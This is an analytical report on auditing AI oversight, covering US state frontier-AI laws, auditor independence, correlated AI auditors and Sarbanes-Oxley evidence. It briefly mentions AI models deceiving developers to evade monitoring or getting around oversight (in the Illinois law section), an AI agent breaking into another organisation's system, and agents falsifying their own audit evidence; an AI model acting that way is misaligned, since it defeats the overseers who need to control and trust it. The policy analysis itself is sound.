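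Three American states regulate a much smaller group of organisations. Their laws concern frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A hospital or bank that only uses such a model has no duties under these laws.

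California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on self-reports. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but neither law requires an audit, so Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment". Illinois's SB 315, signed into law in July 2026, copies most of these requirements and adds an annual independent audit. The table is based on Latham & Watkins' comparison.

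| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | no | every two years | every year |
| Independent audit | no | no | every year |
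| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Lawyers disagree about New York's thresholds. Latham & Watkins treat them as essentially the same as California's, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say New York also has a test of $100 million in computing costs and a higher threshold for catastrophic harm. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls New York's law "amended", so Levi and colleagues may be describing an earlier version.

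All three states let developers comply through an equivalent federal regime if one is created. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, only Illinois requires that regime to include third-party audits. Developers therefore could not use a federal law without such audits to meet the Illinois audit requirement.

### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first reaches the size threshold. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

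The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and issue transparency reports. Section 10 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about how the developer implements its framework. The audit therefore covers some of the developer's self-reports. If the company claims to follow its framework, an auditor would have to check whether that is true.

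The signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any important deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out the framework. It is harder to show that staff have been empowered than that they have been appointed, so an auditor would want to know, for instance, whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release.

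The Illinois law covers more about internal systems than the transparency index does. It requires a developer's framework to address risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around "oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the public has to rely on the auditor and the state to read them critically.

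The Act requires an audit every year but does not specify how many months the auditor must examine, or whether the conclusion should give limited or reasonable assurance. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which leaves much to the auditor's judgement. The duties to have a framework and to have it audited begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts early in 2028 may find little evidence of how the framework works in practice. Developers that have followed a similar framework in California since 2026 will have more evidence to show.

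The biggest limit is that the Act sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. Its operative sections mention "human oversight" only in defining catastrophic risk, which covers harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

How much the audit covers everyday supervision therefore depends on what the developer promises in its framework. If the developer promises that an engineer will review every change an AI agent makes to safety-critical code, the auditor has to check that this happens, but there is much less to test if the developer promises only "appropriate" supervision. Developers can lower the risk of a bad result by promising less. The Act limits this by listing ten topics every framework must address and requiring developers to publish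 a justification for any important change, but it doesn't set how demanding the promises must be.

The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents on time, because incident reporting is in a different section of the Act. The Act also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On the published facts, the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the agent broke into someone else's system. If so, OpenAI's delay in telling Australia would not have missed any deadline under a law like this one.

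Outsiders will see only part of what the auditor finds. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact the copy to remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted copy. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict the auditor's note-taking.

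Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A developer can be liable for skipping the audit, making a false statement or breaking its own framework, but an unfavourable audit is not itself a violation. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company required to hire an auditor. For such companies, customers' reactions to a bad report may matter more than the fine.

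### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

In September 2026 California adopted two laws about AI auditors. The final text of one, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Nobody has to hire one, but a company that does gains some legal benefit, because a court hearing a claim that its AI caused harm can consider the audit, though the audit does not settle the case.

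From 1 January 2029, the second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting certain AI audits. It applies to audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking a developer's compliance with SB 53 would have to register, but an auditor that a bank voluntarily hires to count its loan officers' mistakes might not.

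AB 1405 also requires auditors to tell the client about the limits of their work, including anything within the agreed scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. These disclosures would help readers judge what the audit covered if they saw the report, but the law only requires the auditor to give it to the audited company.

Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders a study of whether a framework for AI auditors would be feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition nevertheless presents the bill as a step towards licensing such auditors in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

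### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Most governments that have written rules for testing general-purpose AI also accept self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills from 19 countries and the European Union. It excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The review identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions.

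Of the 136 provisions, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two and count towards both figures. At least 16 provisions involve neither, and many of these probably set up public institutes or testing programmes without requiring anyone to undergo a test.

Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those require the company that built the model to evaluate it. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's framework law. The EU provision requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by simulating attacks, but does not require an outsider to take part.

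Schwab and colleagues count 43 provisions in these documents that apply to deployers and 40 that apply to developers. The outside checks that exist often come from older forms of supervision. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates advises financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Such a review could find that an attacker can get into the AI system, but it would not measure whether the firm's employees correct the system's mistakes.

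Very few provisions involve checking whether people can control the AI. Tests of whether someone can stop or override a system appear three times in an assessment framework for government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales and once in Indian guidelines. Most provisions that name a test do not specify what result counts as a pass.

The totals count provisions in documents, not how often companies hire auditors. A government that publishes a lot of guidance therefore adds more to them, and Australia alone accounts for 25 of the 136 provisions. Schwab and colleagues also excluded any duty to audit that does not say what the auditor should examine. Including those duties would have raised the number of audit provisions, but probably not the amount of useful checking.

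### A hospital that uses an audited developer's model

Suppose a Chicago hospital in late 2028 uses an AI assistant to recommend which emergency patients can safely go home. A doctor reviews each recommendation before the patient leaves. The assistant's developer also built the frontier model it runs on, and an auditor has just found that the developer substantially complies with the Illinois law.

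One evening the assistant recommends sending home a man with a head injury. It has missed a note that he takes blood thinners, which make bleeding in the brain more likely. The doctor has twelve people waiting and approves the recommendation.

The audit was unlikely to reveal this weakness. The auditor examined how the developer manages catastrophic risks, and an error that harms one patient is far below that threshold. For the same reason, the developer doesn't have to report the case as a critical safety incident. If the doctor complains that reviews are too rushed, she would have to rely on other laws for protection, because the Act's whistleblower rules cover the developer's own risk staff.

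The table traces the checks that might apply to this hospital, or to a similar one in the EU.

| Duty or check | Whom it concerns | What reaches the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | the developer | nothing about her reviews |
| Illinois transparency report | the developer | the model's intended uses and restrictions, if the hospital passes them on |
| Illinois incident reporting | the developer | nothing, unless the harm is extreme |
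| The developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | the developer | nothing directly |
| EU conformity assessment | the developer and its product | a screen and an override function that someone has checked |
| EU deployer duties | the hospital | training, authority and support; logs that an outsider could examine |
| Seeded-error test at the hospital | the doctor and her colleagues | evidence of how many wrong recommendations they catch |

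The EU rules come closer than the Illinois law to covering the doctor's situation. The assistant would probably count as a medical device, so a notified body would normally assess it. From 2 August 2028, that assessment would include the AI Act's requirements for new products. The assessor could ask whether the screen displays the patient's medication next to the recommendation. The hospital would have to give the doctor the training and authority to disagree. But the hospital could meet those duties on paper and still give her too little time, and no one from outside would routinely check.

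Somebody has to examine the hospital itself, because a more thorough audit of the developer would not solve this. The hospital decides how many doctors work on a Friday night, and the number can change without the developer knowing. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is hard to project how people will use an AI system in different settings. Lawmakers have also begun to look at the organisations that use AI. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* lists AB 2575, a bill on how health-care providers use AI to support decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

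The developer's duties can still help the hospital. The Illinois law requires the developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The hospital could repeat its own test after each report, since the new model may make mistakes that the doctors haven't learned to spot. The hospital should also require the developer, by contract, to announce smaller changes, because the law lets the developer decide which modifications are substantial.

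## Independence of the auditor

A hospital that hires an outside auditor to test its doctors' reviews of AI output also needs patients and regulators to believe the result. An outside auditor may still not be independent. It may depend on the hospital for next year's contract, see only the files that managers choose, or be checking a procedure that its own consultants wrote.

An auditor can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. Most of the examples below come from two papers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on similar fields to propose rules for AI auditors.

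| Part of independence | How an outside auditor can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | the client picks an auditor it expects to be lenient | before 2008, banks refused a top rating by one credit rating agency went to another |
| Payment | the client pays, and pays too little for real testing | factories in Gujarat, India, often paid less than the readings cost to take |
| Dismissal | the client can leave after a bad result | car owners avoided emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars |
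| Scope | the client decides which questions the auditor asks | an audit of HireVue, which sells AI for job interviews, covered the documents for one of its assessments |
| Evidence | the client decides what the auditor sees | managers screened documents and interviews before factory audits by PwC, which missed major violations |
| Publication | the client decides who reads the result | HireVue made readers of its audit sign a confidentiality agreement |
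| Separation from the work | the auditor helped design what it checks, or sells the client other services | Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron |

The strongest evidence concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite studies of car inspections, credit ratings, supply chains and accounting that found lower-quality audits where clients chose or paid the auditor. Selling other services can also lower audit quality. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits, although a study of expert reports on company takeovers found no loss of quality.

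Client influence over an audit's scope is harder to judge, because a client often knows best where its system is weak. Pymetrics, another company that sells AI for hiring, helped its auditors frame their questions in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". Its suggestions may have been useful, but an auditor also has to be free to add questions the client would rather avoid.

### The experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat

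Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000.

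Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
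2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

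Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the factories that were under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was actually coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
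| Re-checks of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7 percent of particle readings as above the limit, while the re-checks found 59 percent. Many auditors had evidently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but readings still clustered just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), which suggests that some auditors were still inventing figures.

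Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. The possibility that better auditors chose to work under the new rules therefore does not explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a fall of 28 percent. The estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings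 within the limit barely changed.

Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to lose from an accurate report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the social benefit at $7,300 per factory and the cost at $1,300.

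Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the factories under the new rules just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with some re-checks.

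Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff have any say in the choice. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### From factory emissions to human oversight

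The Gujarat auditors had the same conflict of interest as an auditor a bank hires to check its loan officers. The incentives should therefore be similar, and having someone else repeat part of the work should help here too. Duflo and colleagues caution that other fields may respond differently, and human oversight is harder to re-check than the Gujarat auditors' work.

Two people who sample the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment should get similar readings. The nearest equivalent for human oversight is the share of planted errors that overseers catch, but this share varies much more by chance. Suppose loan officers catch 80 percent of planted errors in the long run. If two honest auditors each plant 60 errors, their results will differ by more than about 14 percentage points one time in twenty. Paying auditors a bonus for matching the re-check would therefore partly reward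 luck. With 600 errors each, the margin falls to about 4.5 points, but few organisations could plant that many without their staff noticing.

Re-checking records is easier. A second auditor can take a sample of the first auditor's cases and check the first auditor's notes against the same files. This would expose an auditor who had invented findings, as many in Gujarat did, but not a test that was too easy.

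Detecting the suspicious cluster of readings in Gujarat also depended on a legal limit and many comparable figures. If a regulator required overseers to catch 90 percent of planted errors and collected the results of hundreds of audits, a cluster of scores at 91 or 92 percent would be a warning sign. No such requirement exists, and audits that report only "effective" or "not effective" provide no scores to compare.

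A customer can check whether the fee for an audit would cover the work required. An auditor who re-examines 299 outputs at 20 minutes each needs about 100 hours for that step alone. If the fee would pay for only 20 hours, the auditor has probably examined far fewer outputs or only glanced at them.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Factories cleaned up because the regulator already punished severe violations. A hospital has less reason to respond to an honest audit if it faces no penalty for poor oversight of its AI and its patients never see the report.

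### When the auditor uses the same AI

Auditors increasingly use AI, for example to read thousands of case files. An auditor with no financial tie to a bank may still use the same AI model as the bank's loan system, and then the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol that takes account of this. The protocol, first published in September 2026, is mainly for audits of AI agents and audits that agents carry out. It gives each audit three scores from 0 to 3, and the lowest is the overall grade.

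| Score | Who controls the auditor | What AI the auditor shares with the system it checks | Who could have falsified the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the system's own operators | the same model, version and tools | the AI agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | a second team in the same reporting line | a different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | the operator or the AI provider, who can rewrite the logs |
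| 2 | a separate organisation that the client hires and pays | at most a cloud service; the model and tools come from another vendor | the provider, but only by inventing a record before it enters a tamper-evident log |
| 3 | a third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | no AI model | only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produces the records |

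If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the client's model to read an AI agent's account of itself, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, and the grade is 0. If either side will not disclose which AI it uses, the second score can be at most 1.

A little probability theory shows why shared AI matters. Suppose the system and the auditor's AI each miss a given kind of fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

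p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the organisation's AI and the auditor's AI each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent get past both. At a correlation of 1, the figure is 10 percent, because the auditor's AI catches none of the faults that the organisation's AI misses.

Running more models adds little independent evidence when their judgments are correlated. By a standard formula from survey sampling, n reviewers with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.44, even though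 the models mostly came from different families. The judges were rating AI-written text, so the figure for audits may differ.

In an audit of human oversight, errors shared by the auditor and the organisation can hide faults and also make good oversight look bad. Suppose the bank's model misreads the payslips of people with two jobs and recommends refusing their loans. A careful loan officer notices the error in one case and approves the loan. If the auditor uses the same model to decide which refusals were wrong, it may misread the payslip too and record the officer's correction as a mistake. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would then get a better score. An auditor can reduce this risk by having people establish the right answers, or by using a fixed calculation wherever the lending rules allow one. People who share no software can still find the same cases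 difficult, so their errors will not be fully independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault. In their model, an outside firm that uses the client's AI model family and tamper-evident records reports 8.9 percent of the faults it is worst at finding, while an in-house team with unrelated AI and the best-protected records reports 51.6 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these figures from assumed values and warn against treating them as real detection rates.

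The model assumes that an outside firm hired and paid by the client will report 90 percent of the faults it catches, which looks generous in light of Gujarat. Under Gujarat's old rules, clients also hired and paid their auditors, who reported only about a third as many excessive readings as the re-checks found. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the auditors never took the readings, but a score of 2 for control clearly doesn't guarantee an honest report.

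Using the lowest score as the grade prevents a strong mandate from masking weak evidence, but it discards information. The in-house team in the example has a grade of 1, yet in the model it does better than an audit that scores 2 on everything, so readers should look at all three scores. The protocol also leaves out some parts of independence, including who sets the scope and whether the auditor helped design the controls.

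Even evidence that nobody can alter may be incomplete. One company applied the protocol to its own records of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have captured only part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander responded by adding a rule that auditors must state what each important record covers and what it leaves out.

### Ways of choosing and paying auditors

Each of the usual remedies deals with only some parts of independence.

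| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | payment | access, and the donors' own interests |
| Pooled fees | payment; also selection if the fund chooses the auditor | who controls the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | selection and dismissal | whether the regulator chooses well |
| Accreditation | competence; a sanction for bad work | the client's influence, if it still chooses and pays |
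| Rotation | closeness between auditor and client | loss of knowledge at each change |
| Cooling-off periods | the lure of a job with the client | friendships and shared opinions |

METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its staff's salaries therefore don't depend on pleasing Anthropic or OpenAI. However, METR uses free access to models and large amounts of free "tokens", the units in which companies measure and sell the use of a model. Either company could end METR's work on that company's unreleased models by withdrawing access. Donors are also unlikely to pay for audits of thousands of hospitals and banks.

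Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that AI companies pay into but do not control. Its administrator would choose the auditor and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. The auditor would get no bonus for finding more faults, since that could also distort a report. A company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement. Some of the paper's contributors work for AI evaluation organisations, which might gain business from such a fund.

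There are partial precedents for making companies fund independent review. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that support the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A fund that companies must pay into by law avoids this reliance. A lighter model may be enough for organisations that only use AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm, choose the reviewer and make the firm pay.

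Accreditation and rotation are weaker remedies on their own. Under the old system, Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could stay with a factory, but they still filed false reports. Certification is more useful if someone re-checks the auditors' work and withdraws certificates from those who do it badly. Desai, whose own firm would be subject to such checks, also wants independent reviews of assessors' quality.

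The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. A study of accounting found few benefits from changing the lead auditor. However, companies corrected their published accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that the new auditors noticed old errors. Rotation also has a drawback, since an auditor new to a large bank may need months to learn how its systems fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

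A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between auditing a company and working for it, whichever comes first. It could matter a good deal in frontier AI, where few people are qualified and many evaluators know the companies' staff socially. Too long a gap would further shrink the small pool of qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a narrower financial rule that bars people from auditing a company if they or a close relative directly own shares in it.

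### Licensed verification bodies

California will approve outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI risks, and other states have similar plans. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five of these organisations. A company that passes their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Ohio is considering a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed body every six months.

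Licensing auditors can exclude unqualified firms and give the state a way to punish bad work. But a company that can choose among several licensed auditors can still look for the most lenient one, and it has more reason to do so if passing the audit brings a legal benefit. To counter this, the state would have to assign the auditor or re-check its work.

Kalkar and colleagues want licences to cover particular kinds of work, because a body that can judge an AI tutor in a classroom may know little about cybersecurity. They also want each finding to apply only to a named version of a system and a specified use, including who has the authority to make decisions. That would suit human oversight, since the same software may have attentive overseers at one hospital and exhausted ones at another. However, four of the eight American laws and bills they list focus mainly on AI models, and three of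 those four deal only with catastrophic risks. Most of the institutions that would certify evaluators and validate their methods don't exist yet.

### Auditors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, to build an evaluation practice. Readers of the practice's reports would need to know what other business the two companies do together.

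The best argument for embedding auditors is that they can see ordinary work. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which found that patients rated hospitals as cleaner around the time of an inspection. Overseers probably also check more carefully during an auditor's visit, but they can't keep that up for a year. An embedded auditor might see an engineer approve an AI agent's changes without reading them, or hear that managers discourage overrides. The auditor can also ask for a file as soon as a question arises, before anyone has time to select or tidy the evidence.

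Embedding auditors in a company makes them more dependent on it. They need its goodwill for their passes, accounts and daily cooperation, and they eat lunch with the people they may have to criticise. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that credit rating teams that dealt directly with clients were less accurate. Research on food inspectors found that frequent contact can build expertise but also makes social pressure and bribery more likely. Kalkar and colleagues add that the companies still set the terms, and that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. They note that Anthropic has promised only "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves open who decides what is enough.

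In audits of human oversight, the access that embedded auditors get is probably worth having if they do not also write the conclusion. They could collect evidence and pass it to colleagues outside the company, who would judge it and move to different clients every few years. A second auditor, neither chosen nor paid by the company, could re-check a random sample of the findings. The contract should let the auditors say publicly if the company refuses them evidence or removes them, because otherwise outsiders might take their silence for approval.

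## Reliability and cost compared

An independent auditor is easier to believe than an organisation that assesses itself, but an audit may not give readers enough extra information to justify its price.

### How far a favourable result should change a reader's mind

Reliability here means how much a favourable audit or self-report should raise a reader's belief that oversight works. It depends on how often the result is favourable when oversight works and how often when it does not. If the two rates are equal, the result is no evidence either way, even if everyone involved is honest.

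In an invented example, an insurer is looking at 100 similar hospitals that use the same AI. It believes that doctors catch enough of the AI's errors in 60 of them, but it doesn't know which 60. Each hospital then reports on itself. Of the 60 hospitals where oversight works, 57 (95 percent) publish a favourable report, but so do 32 (80 percent) of the other 40. Since 57 of the 89 favourable reports are right, a favourable self-report should raise the insurer's estimate of the chance that a hospital's oversight works from 60 percent to 64 percent.

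Now suppose auditors examine the same hospitals. They give a favourable conclusion to 90 percent of the hospitals where oversight works (54) and to 30 percent of the rest (12). This time 54 of the 66 favourable conclusions are right, so the insurer's belief should rise to 82 percent. If p is the initial belief, a the rate of favourable results when oversight works and b the rate when it does not, the new belief is

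pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| Invented example, starting from 60% | Self-report | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable when oversight works | 95% | 90% |
| Favourable when oversight does not work | 80% | 30% |
| Belief after a favourable result | 64% | 82% |
| Belief after an unfavourable result | 27% | 18% |
| Failing hospitals identified, out of 40 | 8 | 28 |

An unfavourable self-report is almost as informative as an unfavourable audit, because few hospitals with good oversight would say that theirs is failing. But self-reports identify only 8 of the 40 failing hospitals, while audits identify 28.

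The audit's advantage comes from passing only 30 percent of the hospitals where oversight doesn't work. If the auditors only checked for signatures, they might pass nearly every hospital in both groups, and the insurer's estimate of the chance that oversight works should stay close to 60 percent. The result also depends on the insurer's starting estimate. If that were 20 percent, a favourable audit would raise it only to 43 percent.

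### Company statements about financial controls

The closest real-world comparison comes from American accounting, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every listed company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls too and give an opinion, called an attestation. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares never had to comply with 404(b), because regulators kept postponing the date and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Some investors therefore get only a self-report on a company's controls, while others also get an outside audit of them.

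Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies and estimated that the exemption saved $388 million from 2007 to 2014. To estimate its costs, they looked at the later earnings and share returns of companies they suspected of wrongly reporting effective controls.

freewritings.law's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (2018), a lawyer's summary of the research, puts the sample at 5,302 exempt firms. About 9.3 percent of those that reported effective controls actually had ineffective ones. Attestation lowers that figure to 5.8 percent.

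| Effect of the exemption | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Weaker operating performance, because companies did not fix their controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late, because investors did not know of the weakness | $935 million |

Adding the two losses together would overstate the harm. The $935 million is a fall in share prices that would otherwise have happened sooner. Investors who bought in the meantime paid too much, but the sellers gained. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and on its own it is almost twice the fees saved.

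Ge and colleagues point out that shareholders of every exempt company save on audit fees, while only shareholders of the companies that misreport bear the losses. A shareholder who trusts a company's managers could therefore sensibly oppose an audit there, even if audits would be worth their cost across all companies.

On these figures, attestation removes nearly two-fifths of the wrong favourable reports, raising the odds that a favourable report is right from about 10 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The improvement is useful but smaller than in the invented example, partly because the self-reports were more reliable to begin with. Managers face legal penalties for false statements, and even exempt companies have an outside auditor for their accounts. The 9.3 percent figure is uncertain because no auditor had given an opinion on those companies' controls, so the researchers had to infer which ones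 were weak.

*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative to SOX*, a study of companies worth less than $150 million, suggests that audits add less. When the smallest of these companies first had to assess their own controls, their risk of material misstatements fell by more than it did at slightly larger companies that also had audits. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making managers assess and report on their controls. But the larger companies had faced the requirements for longer and may have had less left to improve.

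Audits also miss many weak controls. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had given adverse opinions on the controls of 34 percent of these companies while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had given the other 66 percent favourable opinions, which they revised after the problems became public. If the auditors in the invented example passed 66 percent of failing hospitals instead of 30 percent, a favourable audit would raise the insurer's belief to only 67 percent, slightly more than a self-report does.

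The 66 percent figure probably makes auditors look worse than they are, because the study covered only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. If an auditor found a weak control early and the company fixed it, the company may have had nothing to correct later.

Corrections are an awkward measure because a company with very poor controls may never discover its errors. SEC figures reproduced by GAO show little difference between comparable groups. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 percent of the smallest, exempt companies made material corrections each year, compared with 2.7 percent of companies in the next size group, which had audits. Newly listed "emerging growth" companies, which are also exempt, had a rate of 4 percent, but they are younger and might have made more mistakes even with an audit.

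Self-reports can be candid when the law prescribes their content. In fiscal year 2021, managers admitted that controls were ineffective in 23.7 percent of their reports, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. Among companies reporting for the first time, the share was 55.2 percent. Auditors gave an adverse assessment in 5.8 percent of cases. The companies that need an auditor's attestation are mostly larger and have better controls, so the lower rate does not show that auditors are more lenient than managers.

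However, admitting weaknesses can be expensive. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, a study described by Global Compliance News, found that companies that had disclosed weak controls were generally more likely to face penalties if they later corrected their accounts than companies that had kept quiet. Managers who have disclosed a problem can hardly claim that they did not know about it. A hospital that admits its doctors miss many of an AI's errors would be in the same position if a patient later sued.

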